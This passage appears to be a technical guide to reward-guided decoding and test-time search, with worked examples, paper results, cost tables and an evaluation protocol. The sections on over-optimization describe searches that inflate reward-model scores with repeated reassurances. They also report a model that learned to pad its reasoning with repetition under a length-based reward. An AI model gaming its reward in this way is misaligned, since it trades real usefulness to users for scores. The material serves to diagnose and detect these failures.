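When a dropped response wins, completing the same prefix several more times shows whether the scorer rated the prefix too low or the first completion was lucky. A person or an independent judge should also compare the dropped response with the one the user received, since the final reward can be wrong too. Sun and colleagues suggest adapting the rejection rate to the prompt, so the developer should break down the results by type of request. If most of the lost winners come from one type, such as stories or long proofs, the developer can lower the rate for that type and keep the savings on the rest.

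## When early choices go wrong

A blockwise search chooses each block before generating the rest of the response. The table lists three openings for the unicorn answer, with invented rewards. The search keeps the opening with the highest score, samples four candidates for the second block, each of which completes the response, and returns the best of the four resulting responses.

| Opening | Rewards of the finished answers | True V | Score | Average reward after best-of-4 |
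|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, unicorns were considered | Always 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| No. Unicorns are mythical creatures | Always 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Medieval people believed in unicorns | 4 in 30% of cases, otherwise 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The search keeps "Yes" and returns an answer worth 1. Choosing an opening at random would have averaged 2.3.

The immediate cause is a wrong score. If the scorer had given the true V for each opening, the search would have reached "No" and a reward of 2.5.

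Even a correct V can mislead because it averages over endings, as in the earlier choice between prefixes A and B. The prefix "Medieval people believed in unicorns" usually ends badly, but if we sample four second blocks, the probability that at least one reaches the answer worth 4 is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%.

The search also cannot undo its choice of "Yes", even though the low scores of the second blocks show that it was a mistake. Every ending of "Yes" is worth 1, so sampling 400 second blocks instead of four would not improve the result. Pruning has the same weakness when it drops a candidate that would have scored highest in the end.

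### When the correct average misleads

A wide beam doesn't always protect against a misleading average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an extreme example, shown here for a response of 20 random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is 1/512 whatever follows. If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise.

After ten bits, V is 1/512 for every prefix that starts with 1 and 1/1,024 for every prefix that starts with 0. Since 512 prefixes start with 1, a beam of up to 512 keeps only those, and the search returns a reward of 1/512. A sampler that draws each bit in proportion to its base probability times V starts with 0 a third of the time. When it does, the exact values lead it to the reward of 1, so its average reward is about 1/3. Beam search does better than sampling on other problems, but here it fails even though V is exact.

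### How small errors multiply

Sampling in proportion to value is exact only if the values are exact. A prefix's value is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of it, or the chance of success when the reward is 0 or 1. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* uses an example with a three-letter alphabet to show how a small error in this value grows over a response.

The base model writes H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A response without a c earns 1 and any other response earns 0. The value of a prefix of h letters is therefore

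V = (2/3)^(H−h) if the prefix contains no c, and 0 otherwise

With exact values, the sampler never writes c and chooses a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10% and makes no other error. The sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%, instead of 50% at every position. Over 100 letters, the response of all a's becomes (2.2/2.1)^100, or about 105, times as probable as it should be.

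Total variation distance measures the overall damage. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this example it is about 19% for 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. The paper proves that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times √H until it reaches a constant level.

Every response in this example still avoids c, so the error distorts the mix of responses without lowering the reward. A delayed score, however, does lower the reward. Suppose the response is a string of zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and the best trade-off between reward and drift chooses 1 for 73% of the digits. If the score reflects each digit only after the next one appears, both candidates for the next digit get the same score, so the sampler chooses 1 only half the time. Ordinary reward models can have a similar delay,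 as when the score for the explanation of variance recovered only after the formula appeared.

Errors don't multiply in this way if the estimates are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other reward. The implicit reward of a preference-tuned model has this property because it comes from the probabilities of an actual language model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* offers this as an explanation for evidence that implicit values steer individual tokens better than separately trained value functions do.

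### A random walk that can step back

The paper's remedy, VGB, lets the search erase text. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes, where each step either adds a token or removes the last one. From a prefix p, with estimated value V̂, the walk chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

- Remove the last token, with weight V̂(p).
- Add a token x, with weight π_ref(x | p) · V̂(p + x), for each possible x.

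The walk can only lengthen an empty prefix and only shorten a complete response. In the version the paper analyses, the walk also stays in place half the time to ensure that it settles into a stable distribution.

In the unicorn example with β = 1, an answer that opens with "Yes" has a value of e¹ = 2.7 and one that opens with "No" has a value of e³ = 20.1. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives the prefix "Yes" a value of 20.1 but correctly scores its continuations at 2.7. A one-way sampler would open with "Yes" 60% of the time instead of 17%, and could not undo that choice. At "Yes", VGB steps back with probability 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or 88%, because the same high value that made the walk more likely to enter "Yes" is also the weight for stepping back. With correct values, it would step back half the time.

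This cancellation is exact for complete responses. The walk crosses each link in the tree equally often in both directions, in proportion to the base probability of the longer prefix times its estimated value. A complete response y has only one link, so in the long run the walk visits it in proportion to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the ideal distribution. Errors in the estimated values of intermediate prefixes change how long the walk takes to converge, but not the distribution of complete responses it converges to.

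The guarantee requires the sampler to have the exact final reward and an estimated value for every prefix that is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The number of steps then grows in proportion to H² · (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk stops at a complete response only about once in H runs, so the total work grows as H³, though a modified version reduces this to H².

For a 256-token response, working in eight blocks of 32 tokens instead of token by token reduces H² from 65,536 to 64. The accuracy condition is harder to meet, because the values are exponentials. At β = 0.7, an error of one reward point puts a value off by a factor of 4.2, which multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 300.

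A second theorem replaces the worst-case condition with a limit on average errors and doesn't require the exact reward. The algorithm then needs more steps, and the theorem guarantees only that typical responses from the ideal distribution remain reasonably likely. The errors must be averaged over responses from the ideal distribution, and the limit must severely restrict large errors. The paper proves that a small mean squared error in the soft value isn't enough for any algorithm that lacks the true final reward. This matters because developers usually judge value functions by average errors of this kind.

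VGB also can't correct errors in the final reward. If a reward model scores certain kinds of complete responses too highly, the walk converges to a distribution that gives them too much probability.

### What VGB achieved in experiments

The experiments used a faster version of VGB that stops at the first complete response, which can bias the result. On the three-letter task with trained value functions, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than one-way sampling, and its advantage grew as responses lengthened from 5 to 10 letters. On a task designed so that the value function detects some errors one token late, VGB found correct responses in less time.

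In a third test, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and a method that samples blocks in proportion to their value, using blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and up to 32 candidates. The test used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets, such as "[()]", with a prompt that differed from most of its training data. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, even when it made about as many calls to the base model.

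The results were less clear when Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct mix of test lengths better than one-way sampling, with an error of 70 (standard error 8) against 92 (standard error 7). The two methods were about equal on the types of object tested and the share of distinct tests.

VGB also helped without a trained value function. In a task to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's text more coherent than text from a sampler that only blocks forbidden tokens. The experiments used small models and short texts, and the gains usually took extra computation. They support the idea of stepping back, but they don't yet support using it with a reward model for ordinary chat.

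### Backing up several tokens at once

VGB removes one token at a time, while a simpler method erases a fixed number whenever a verifier rejects the prefix. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested the simpler method on balanced brackets. They used a program to find prefixes after which their model had written a wrong bracket, then measured how often the model completed those prefixes correctly.

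| Tokens erased before continuing | Valid strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Erasing only the last token helped little, because the model then continued from nearly the same unusual text that had led to the mistake. The gain from erasing eight tokens probably overstates what an assistant could achieve, because this apparently erased part of the prompt too. The complete strings had 32 brackets and the original prompts had at least 25, so the model had added at most seven.

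In this test, the program supplied the positions of the errors. Botta and colleagues also trained a verifier, a single linear layer on the model's internal state, to detect them. Using the verifier to backtrack up to four times, by six tokens each time, raised accuracy on the same prefixes to 92.1%. On 10,000 new prompts, with up to four backtracks of four tokens each, errors fell from 240 to 179 when the model sampled only from its more probable tokens, and from 462 to 200 when sampling was unrestricted.

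When CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, could back up and rewrite text that a verifier flagged as wrong, the share of requested Python tests that were both correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With random verifier scores, the share was 66.3%, so the gain probably came from detecting errors rather than from rewriting at random. The standard errors were between 1 and 4 points, so some doubt remains. Backing up only when the verifier was very confident of an error worked better than using a 50% threshold (71.4% against 67.6%), because each response could back up only four times.

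### Keeping a weighted population

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) doesn't erase text. It carries a population of prefixes, called particles, and lets lower-scoring ones survive some of the time:

1. Start with N copies of the empty prefix.
2. Extend each particle by one block from the base model.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by a reward factor for the new text.
4. If the weights become too uneven, draw N particles at random in proportion to their weights, allowing duplicates, and make the weights equal again.
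5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then sample one by weight or return the one with the highest score.

In the blockwise example, weighting the four openings by exp(score) gives them shares of 10%, 54%, 30% and 7%. Blockwise best-of-n keeps only the opening with 54%, while drawing four times in proportion to the shares keeps at least one copy of the runner-up 75% of the time. To decide when to redraw, the software computes the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 2.5, so the four particles are about as informative as 2.5 equally weighted ones.

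Frequent redrawing makes the particles less diverse. Suppose 16 particles start with different openings and the search redraws them eight times. Even if their weights are always equal, two final particles chosen at random share an opening 40% of the time, because each redraw copies some particles several times and drops others. A prefix can't be recovered once its last copy disappears, so SMC reduces the risk of an irreversible mistake but doesn't remove it.

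### Block weights and lookahead

*Sampling for Quality* uses SMC with a reward factor at each block. The prefix-only form weights particles using only the text so far. The lookahead form also includes the expected product of future reward factors in the weight, estimated from rollouts. If that expectation were exact, the particles' target at every stage would match the distribution of prefixes under the final target.

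Rollouts for every particle would take a lot of compute, so the full method uses prefix-only weights while generating blocks and lookahead only for repairs. After redrawing, it finds duplicates with low rewards and proposes a new last block for each. It runs two rollouts from each of the old and new versions to estimate how they would turn out, then accepts the replacement with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare. The main tests used 16 particles, with blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and 64 for code.

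| Task and base model | Best-of-n | Prefix-only SMC | SMC with lookahead repairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 42.0% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 53.7% |
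| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 43.3% | 62.8% | 78.1% | 52.4% |

MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains Python programming tasks. The paper's abstract reports the first figure in the lookahead column as 78.4%. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning baseline, was trained on mathematics, so HumanEval puts it at a disadvantage.

The HumanEval figures don't show how SMC would perform with an imperfect reward model. SMC's reward came partly from running unit tests, and unit tests were also used to judge whether an answer was correct. In the paper's comparison of token budgets, best-of-n ranked programs only by their probability under the base model, so it lacked information that SMC had.

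Prefix-only SMC is the fairer baseline because it used the same rewards as the full method. The full method beat it by 3 to 9 points on MATH500 and 9 to 15 on HumanEval, but the experiment added rollouts and block replacement together, so it can't separate their effects. Extra tokens alone don't explain the gain on code, because on 82 HumanEval tasks prefix-only SMC levelled off at 73%, while the full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem. Gains were smaller on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, the full method scored 42.4% on GPQA, slightly below the 43.0% from ordinary low-temperature sampling without a reward.

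### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved that the total variation distance between SMC's output and the ideal distribution is at most

√(H² · C · (1 + D)/N)

H is the number of blocks and N the number of particles. C is the largest factor by which ideal steering multiplies the probability of any next block, and D measures the scorer's error. With eight blocks, C = 2 and an exact scorer, the formula gives 12,800 as the number of particles needed to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Practical searches use far fewer, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what affects accuracy than for choosing the number of particles.

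SMC can run its particles in parallel, so its waiting time grows in proportion to H, while VGB's grows at least as fast as H². But even with an exact scorer, SMC needs more particles as responses get longer. It decides which particles to keep by comparing them with one another, which adds random error that one-way sampling with exact values avoids. Golowich and colleagues remove this problem by accepting or rejecting each new block separately. They also prove that when the scorer has moderate errors, any population method without lookahead needs more particles as H grows.

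On MATH500, SMC and best-of-n were each run 100 times per problem with N = 32 and the same process reward model. SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average didn't come from just a few of them. However, on ten problems examined closely, a larger measured scorer error often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theorem suggests. The paper suggests that sharper scores may remove wrong solutions more effectively, even if they also remove some correct ones. Losing some correct solutions can be acceptable because a search for one right answer doesn't need to reproduce the whole ideal distribution.

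Stepping back may work better when the mix of outputs matters. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to continuous generation, where a model repeatedly adds noise to a sample and removes it. The method reached similar accuracy at every level of scorer error tested, though larger errors required more repetitions. SMC with a limited number of particles still produced a distorted mix of outputs when the errors were large.

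### Why repeated selection over-optimizes

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate at every block can also repeat the same scoring error throughout a reply. Suppose a scorer overrates reassuring phrases, and the base model puts one in 20% of its blocks. An ordinary eight-block reply then contains 1.6 on average. If nothing else affects the score, best-of-4 over whole replies raises the average to 2.8. Blockwise best-of-4 generates the same number of tokens but finds a reassuring candidate in 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of rounds, so its replies average 4.7. One reassurance may help a worried user, but a fifth probably doesn't, even though it still raises the reward model's score.

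Short blocks amplify such errors for the same reason they gain real reward with few samples. The proof in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* adds up small rewards, and it holds whether those rewards are real or mistaken.

Sriraman and Block explain why testing a reward model on ordinary responses doesn't rule this out. Their analysis assumes that the reward model usually ranks two typical base-model responses correctly, but selecting from many candidates favours rare responses that the reward model may misjudge. Their variant of best-of-n prevents this by penalizing candidates that are unlikely under the base model, but applying the penalty at each block would need to be tested separately.

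### Signs to watch for

Growing length is one of the easiest signs to measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that responses approached the maximum length during PPO training. Decoding can also lengthen responses, as blockwise selection for helpfulness and harmlessness did. It can shorten them too, and some of the searches by Snell and colleagues ended in solutions of only one or two steps. A developer should therefore compare the whole distribution of lengths with the base model's.

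Repetition often accompanies extra length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with a reward that depended on length learned to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Penalizing repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved results. This evidence comes from training, but the share of repeated phrases is just as easy to record during a search.

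When candidates are nearly identical, choosing among them makes little difference. In a beam search or SMC, this can be detected by counting the distinct first blocks among the surviving candidates. If most survivors share the same first block by the second round, a larger population will mostly produce more versions of the same answer. Similar candidates aren't always a fault, because a factual question may have only one sensible reply. A useful baseline is the number of distinct first blocks among independent samples for the same prompt.

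The strongest sign is that the reward model's score rises while an independent judge's rating does not. CARDS came close to this with Mistral-7B, where almost none of the gain appeared in a second reward model's scores, though GPT-4's rating did rise.

The independent judge must also have a reliable basis for its verdict. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used language models to select the best of 16 programs without a reference solution, then checked the programs with unit tests. The approval rate exceeded the rate of correct programs by 59 percentage points when Qwen3-1.7B was the judge and by 38 points with Qwen3-8B. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under one set of instructions, but approved too many of the same programs when one word was changed. Asking a judge to write its own solution first reduced the excess approval only if the judge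 could solve the problem.

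## Counting the cost and testing the result

Papers on these methods measure cost in different ways, so a search can look efficient in one paper and slow in another. Five quantities matter to a developer:

- generated tokens, including those the search discards
- scorer calls, and how much text the scorer reads in each
- memory, mainly for the KV cache
- time to first text, which is how long the user waits before seeing anything
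- total latency, the time until the answer is complete

Reducing one cost often raises another. Li and colleagues designed CARDS to balance generated tokens against scorer calls.

### Five methods on one answer

The table compares five methods on a 256-token answer. The tree search has four layers of 64 tokens, and after each of the first three it keeps four prefixes and generates four continuations of each. The halving search drops half of its candidates at 64 tokens and half of the rest at 128. The lookahead search compares ten candidates for every token, each with a 32-token rollout. The times assume that the GPU generates all candidates in parallel at 40 tokens per second each, and that each round of scoring takes 0.1 seconds.

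| Method | Tokens generated | Scorer calls | Most response tokens in memory | First text | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 4,096 | 16 | 4,096 | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Blockwise search, K = 16, 32-token blocks | 4,096 | 128 | 736 | 0.9 s | 7.2 s |
| Tree with 16 roots | 4,096 | 64 | Up to 1,792 | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Halving 16 candidates twice | 2,048 | 28 | 1,024 | 6.7 s | 6.7 s |
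| Lookahead at every token | 81,920 | 2,560 | About 580 | 0.9 s | 230 s |

Halving the candidates saves half the tokens but no time, because the model still has to finish the remaining candidates. Latency depends mostly on how many steps must happen one after another. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that best-of-n takes only modestly longer as n grows, whereas beam search has to proceed step by step. Lookahead has by far the longest sequence of steps. It shows its first token quickly, but each further token takes 0.9 seconds, and it uses as many tokens as best-of-320.

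The times understate how long blockwise search takes if scoring interrupts generation for more than 0.1 seconds. Using 16-token blocks, Son and colleagues measured the latency of blockwise search at about three times that of best-of-16.

Counting scorer calls also understates the computation needed to score unfinished text. If the scorer rereads the whole response at every call, it reads 4,096 response tokens for best-of-16, 10,240 for the tree and 18,432 for blockwise search. If the scorer is also as large as the base model, scoring the text could take more computation than generating it. *KV-PRM* (2026) identifies the scorer as a bottleneck in search and proposes one that uses the KV cache the generating model has already computed instead of processing the text again.

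### What a shared prefix saves

The figures in the memory column are for software that stores a shared prefix only once. In the last round of the blockwise search, all 16 candidates begin with the same 224 tokens, so the cache holds 224 + 16 × 32 = 736 tokens. With a separate copy of the prefix for each candidate, it would hold 4,096 tokens, as many as best-of-16.

Keeping the cache between rounds also saves computation. Without it, the base model would reprocess the prefix for each candidate at the start of each block, which adds up to 14,336 tokens over the whole answer. That is 3.5 times as many tokens as the search generates, though processing existing tokens is faster than generating new ones.

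How much of the cache candidates share can affect running time more than the number of operations does. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) timed three tree searches on 100 mathematics problems with a 34-billion-parameter model and 256 candidates per step. All three had similar numbers of operations and model calls, but REBASE took much longer because it spreads its continuations over more prefixes than beam search does, so its candidates shared less of the cache. With less sharing, the GPU has more data to load at each step. If the cache outgrows memory, the software must also split the candidates into successive batches or delete parts of the cache and recompute them later.

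Beam search shares more of the cache because its candidates tend to descend from a few prefixes, but that lack of variety lowers its accuracy. To preserve useful variety, ETS chooses a set of prefixes with high scores and different meanings at each step, and applies a penalty for every separate branch it has to store. Compared with REBASE, ETS reduced average cache size by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4, with little loss of accuracy.

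### Latency on a busy server

Searches over reasoning steps also lose time because steps differ in length, so candidates that finish a step early must wait for the others. Jeong and colleagues measured this waiting with a 3-billion-parameter model and beams of four and eight candidates. It took up 20% to 55% of the total running time on the median problem, and a larger share on harder problems. Fixed-length blocks avoid most of it.

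Letting candidates that finish early continue generating text shortens the wait when the server has few requests, but some of the extra text comes from candidates the search later drops. With a beam of four, the average number of active candidates per request rose from about three to six, and the scorer ran two to three times as often. With more than eight simultaneous requests, each token took longer to generate than if the early finishers had waited.

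Jeong and colleagues' serving system, SpecScale, recovers much of this loss. It prunes candidates that can no longer be selected, computes next-token probabilities once for candidates whose text is still identical, and groups scoring jobs into larger batches. On MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter model and a scorer of the same size, it handled 2.18 times as much work per second as the unmodified method. Developers should therefore measure latency at the number of simultaneous requests they expect, since a test with one request on an idle GPU can favour the wrong method.

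### Letting a small model propose the blocks

A large base model generates text slowly, but it can process a whole block in one pass. A search can therefore use a small draft model to generate the candidates and the base model only to check them. But the candidates then follow the draft model's distribution instead of the base model's.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, correct for this by adjusting the reward. With β as the penalty for drift, the adjusted reward of a block y is

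r̃(y) = r(y) + β · log [π_ref(y) / π_draft(y)]

The second term raises the score of text that the base model considers more likely than the draft model does. Guided Speculative Inference (GSI) uses it as follows:

1. The draft model writes n versions of the next reasoning step.
2. The base model reads them and computes their probabilities, and a process reward model scores them.
3. The search picks one version at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̃/β).
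4. If its adjusted reward is at least 0.5, the search keeps it.
5. Otherwise the base model writes n versions itself, and the search picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

The correction works because π_draft(y) · exp(r̃(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the ideal distribution. In the unicorn example with β = 1, suppose the draft model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10%, compared with 60% and 40% for the base model. Each "Yes" then gets a weight of e¹ · 0.6/0.9 = 1.8, and each "No" gets e³ · 0.4/0.1 = 80. Multiplying these weights by the draft model's probabilities and normalizing gives 17% and 83%, the same as steering the base model directly.

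This holds only with enough drafts. If the draft model writes four openings, there is a 66% chance that none of them is "No", and the search can only choose among those four, however it weights them. The fallback covers such cases. With a threshold of 2 in this example, the search would reject any "Yes" because its adjusted reward is 0.6, and the base model would write new openings.

Geuter and colleagues prove that GSI without the fallback comes within a KL divergence of ε of the ideal distribution for a single step. For rewards between 0 and 1, this requires

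n ≥ (C · e^(2/β) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

where C is the average of (π_ref/π_draft)² over the draft model's samples. With C = 3, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 201 drafts are enough. But the experiments used a β of 0.05 (written in the paper as its inverse, 20), for which the formula gives about 7 × 10^18. The theorem explains the form of the correction but guarantees nothing about the tested system.

### How GSI performed

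The tests used five sets of mathematics and science questions. For Qwen2.5-Math, the draft model had 1.5 billion parameters and the base model had 7 billion. For Qwen3, the sizes were 1.7 billion and 14 billion. The table gives average accuracy with n = 16 and the time per problem, which is the published time per step multiplied by the number of steps. Reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method, accepts drafts based on their reward, without the probability correction.

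| Method, n = 16 | Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model only | 57.8%, 5.4 s | 58.5%, 26 s |
| Reward-guided speculative decoding | 58.7%, 6.3 s | 60.9%, 28 s |
| GSI | 60.0%, 8.2 s | 66.9%, 33 s |
| Base model only | 62.1%, 9.9 s | 69.4%, 45 s |

The correction helped. The earlier method accepted 97% to 98% of its drafts, so it did little better than the draft model alone, while GSI accepted 82% and 92%. But GSI sometimes rejected correct steps because the base model would have worded them differently. At β = 0.05, a step with a reward of 0.7 falls below the threshold if the base model gives it a probability about 150 (e⁵) times lower than the draft model does.

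GSI reduced latency by up to 28% compared with a base-model search at the same n. However, taking fewer samples from the base model also saves time. With n = 4, the base-model search scored 61.3% in 5.8 seconds with Qwen2.5-Math and 68.9% in 21 seconds with Qwen3, and in both cases it was faster and more accurate than GSI with n = 16. With Qwen3, even one base-model sample per step, with no selection, scored 67.5%, about the same as GSI with 256 drafts (67.2%). GSI also occupied three GPUs, one for each model, while a base-model search needs only two.

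### Starting with the large model

*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, starting the search with the base model and switching to the draft model once a candidate's reward passes a threshold. The researchers chose this order after an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the first eight steps of each solution, and either that model or a 1.5-billion-parameter one finished it. The small model solved nearly as many problems as the large one when the first eight steps had a high reward, but almost none when they had a low reward.

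With Qwen models, SPECS was at least as accurate as beam search with the base model in all nine combinations of dataset and width, and the paper reports latency savings of up to about 18%. With Llama models, it was 4% to 47% slower than base-model beam search across the nine combinations, though usually at least as accurate. The base model wrote 78% to 98% of the steps in the Llama tests, so the draft model had little chance to save time.

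### Several draft models

A draft model can also fail because it almost never writes some of the texts the base model would. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) reduces this risk by dividing the n drafts among several small models. For each text the base model might write, it is then enough that at least one of the small models can write it.

Rowan and Khisti's best weighting, called the balance heuristic, replaces π_draft in the correction with the average probability of the text under all the draft models. Suppose the base model opens with "No" 40% of the time, draft model A 10% and draft model B 60%. If A writes "No", dividing by A's probability alone gives a ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4, while dividing by the average gives 0.4/0.35 = 1.14. Averaging prevents extreme weights on text that one draft model rarely writes. They prove that this weighting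 minimizes their upper bound on the KL divergence from the ideal distribution, though not necessarily the divergence itself.

They tested three 1.5-billion-parameter draft models, specialized in mathematics, code and general instructions, on 100 questions each from MMLU-Pro and MATH-500. Averaged over seven values of n from 3 to 192, the balance heuristic solved 45% of MMLU-Pro questions and 86% of MATH-500 questions. GSI with only the mathematics model solved 45% and 87%. The extra probability calculations added 3% to 10% to the time per step. Combining the models is therefore a way to protect against choosing a bad draft model, but these tests didn't include a bad one.

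GSI, SPECS and the extension to several draft models were all tested on reasoning tasks, using scorers made for reasoning steps. They have not been tested on helpfulness or harmlessness. Chat replies also lack the clear step boundaries that these methods use to divide text into blocks.

### A protocol for judging a search

These papers show how easily a comparison can favour the new method. A fair test follows seven rules:

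1. Use the same scorer in every arm. Otherwise a better scorer can pass for a better search, as happened with much of TreeBoN's gain.
2. Give every method the same compute, and plot quality against GPU-seconds and latency over a range of settings. GPU-seconds multiply running time by the number of GPUs, so a method can't hide its cost by running on more of them. All methods should run on the same inference software.
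3. Judge the results with a model or person that played no part in the search. Qiu and colleagues also randomized the order in which their judge saw the two responses, which prevents a preference for the first or second position from favouring one method.
4. Control for length. Sun and colleagues reported win rates with and without a correction for length. The correction raised Speculative Rejection's average win rate over best-of-120 from 66% to 70%, so longer answers don't explain its lead.
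5. Measure drift or diversity. The KL formulas for search give only upper bounds, such as the one Mudgal and colleagues used. A practical substitute is to run the search five times on each of 20 prompts and compare the variety of the answers with that of ordinary base-model samples.
6. Use enough prompts to detect the difference the test is looking for.
7. Tune best-of-n as carefully as the search, including n and the sampling temperature, and tune both on prompts outside the test set.

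The way settings are chosen can change which method scores higher. The main SPECS figures for Qwen come from an exhaustive search over settings. Cemri and colleagues also tried a simpler selection rule and call the loss negligible, but accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6 points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. With the settings chosen by the simpler rule, SPECS scored below base-model beam search at every width on AMC23 and OlympiadBench, though it still scored higher on MATH500.

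### How many prompts are enough

A 60% win rate on 100 prompts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this far from 50% in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. This is encouraging but doesn't settle which method is better.

The next table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the 5% significance level, ignoring ties.

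| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 195 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

Repeating the search on the same prompts, as in TreeBoN's three runs, helps less than adding new prompts. When the goal is to choose between two searches, the judge should compare their responses directly, because subtracting their win rates against a common baseline combines the uncertainty of both.

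### Choosing a method

The table lists a starting point for each constraint. Every choice still has to beat best-of-n under the protocol above.

| Constraint | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users must see text while the model writes | Blockwise best-of-n | The scorer ranks blocks reliably at a length that meets the latency limit |
| Memory is short and users can wait for the full answer | Early stopping with gradual halving | The cuts rarely drop the eventual winner |
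| The answer must obey a hard rule that software can check | An instruction in the prompt, then best-of-n with the checker | If almost no samples pass, try a short lookahead |
| The scorer is weak on unfinished text | Best-of-n on complete responses | The scorer agrees with an independent judge on complete responses |
| The scorer usually ranks the best prefix near the top, but not first | Beam search over blocks | The surviving prefixes remain different from one another |
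| Requests vary widely in difficulty and arrive one at a time | Segment resampling | Few segments reach the limit on draws |
| The base model is slow and a good small model from the same family exists | Draft-model proposals | They beat taking fewer samples from the base model |
| The provider returns text but no token probabilities | Beam search over long blocks with a separate scorer | The cost of resending the prefix for each block |
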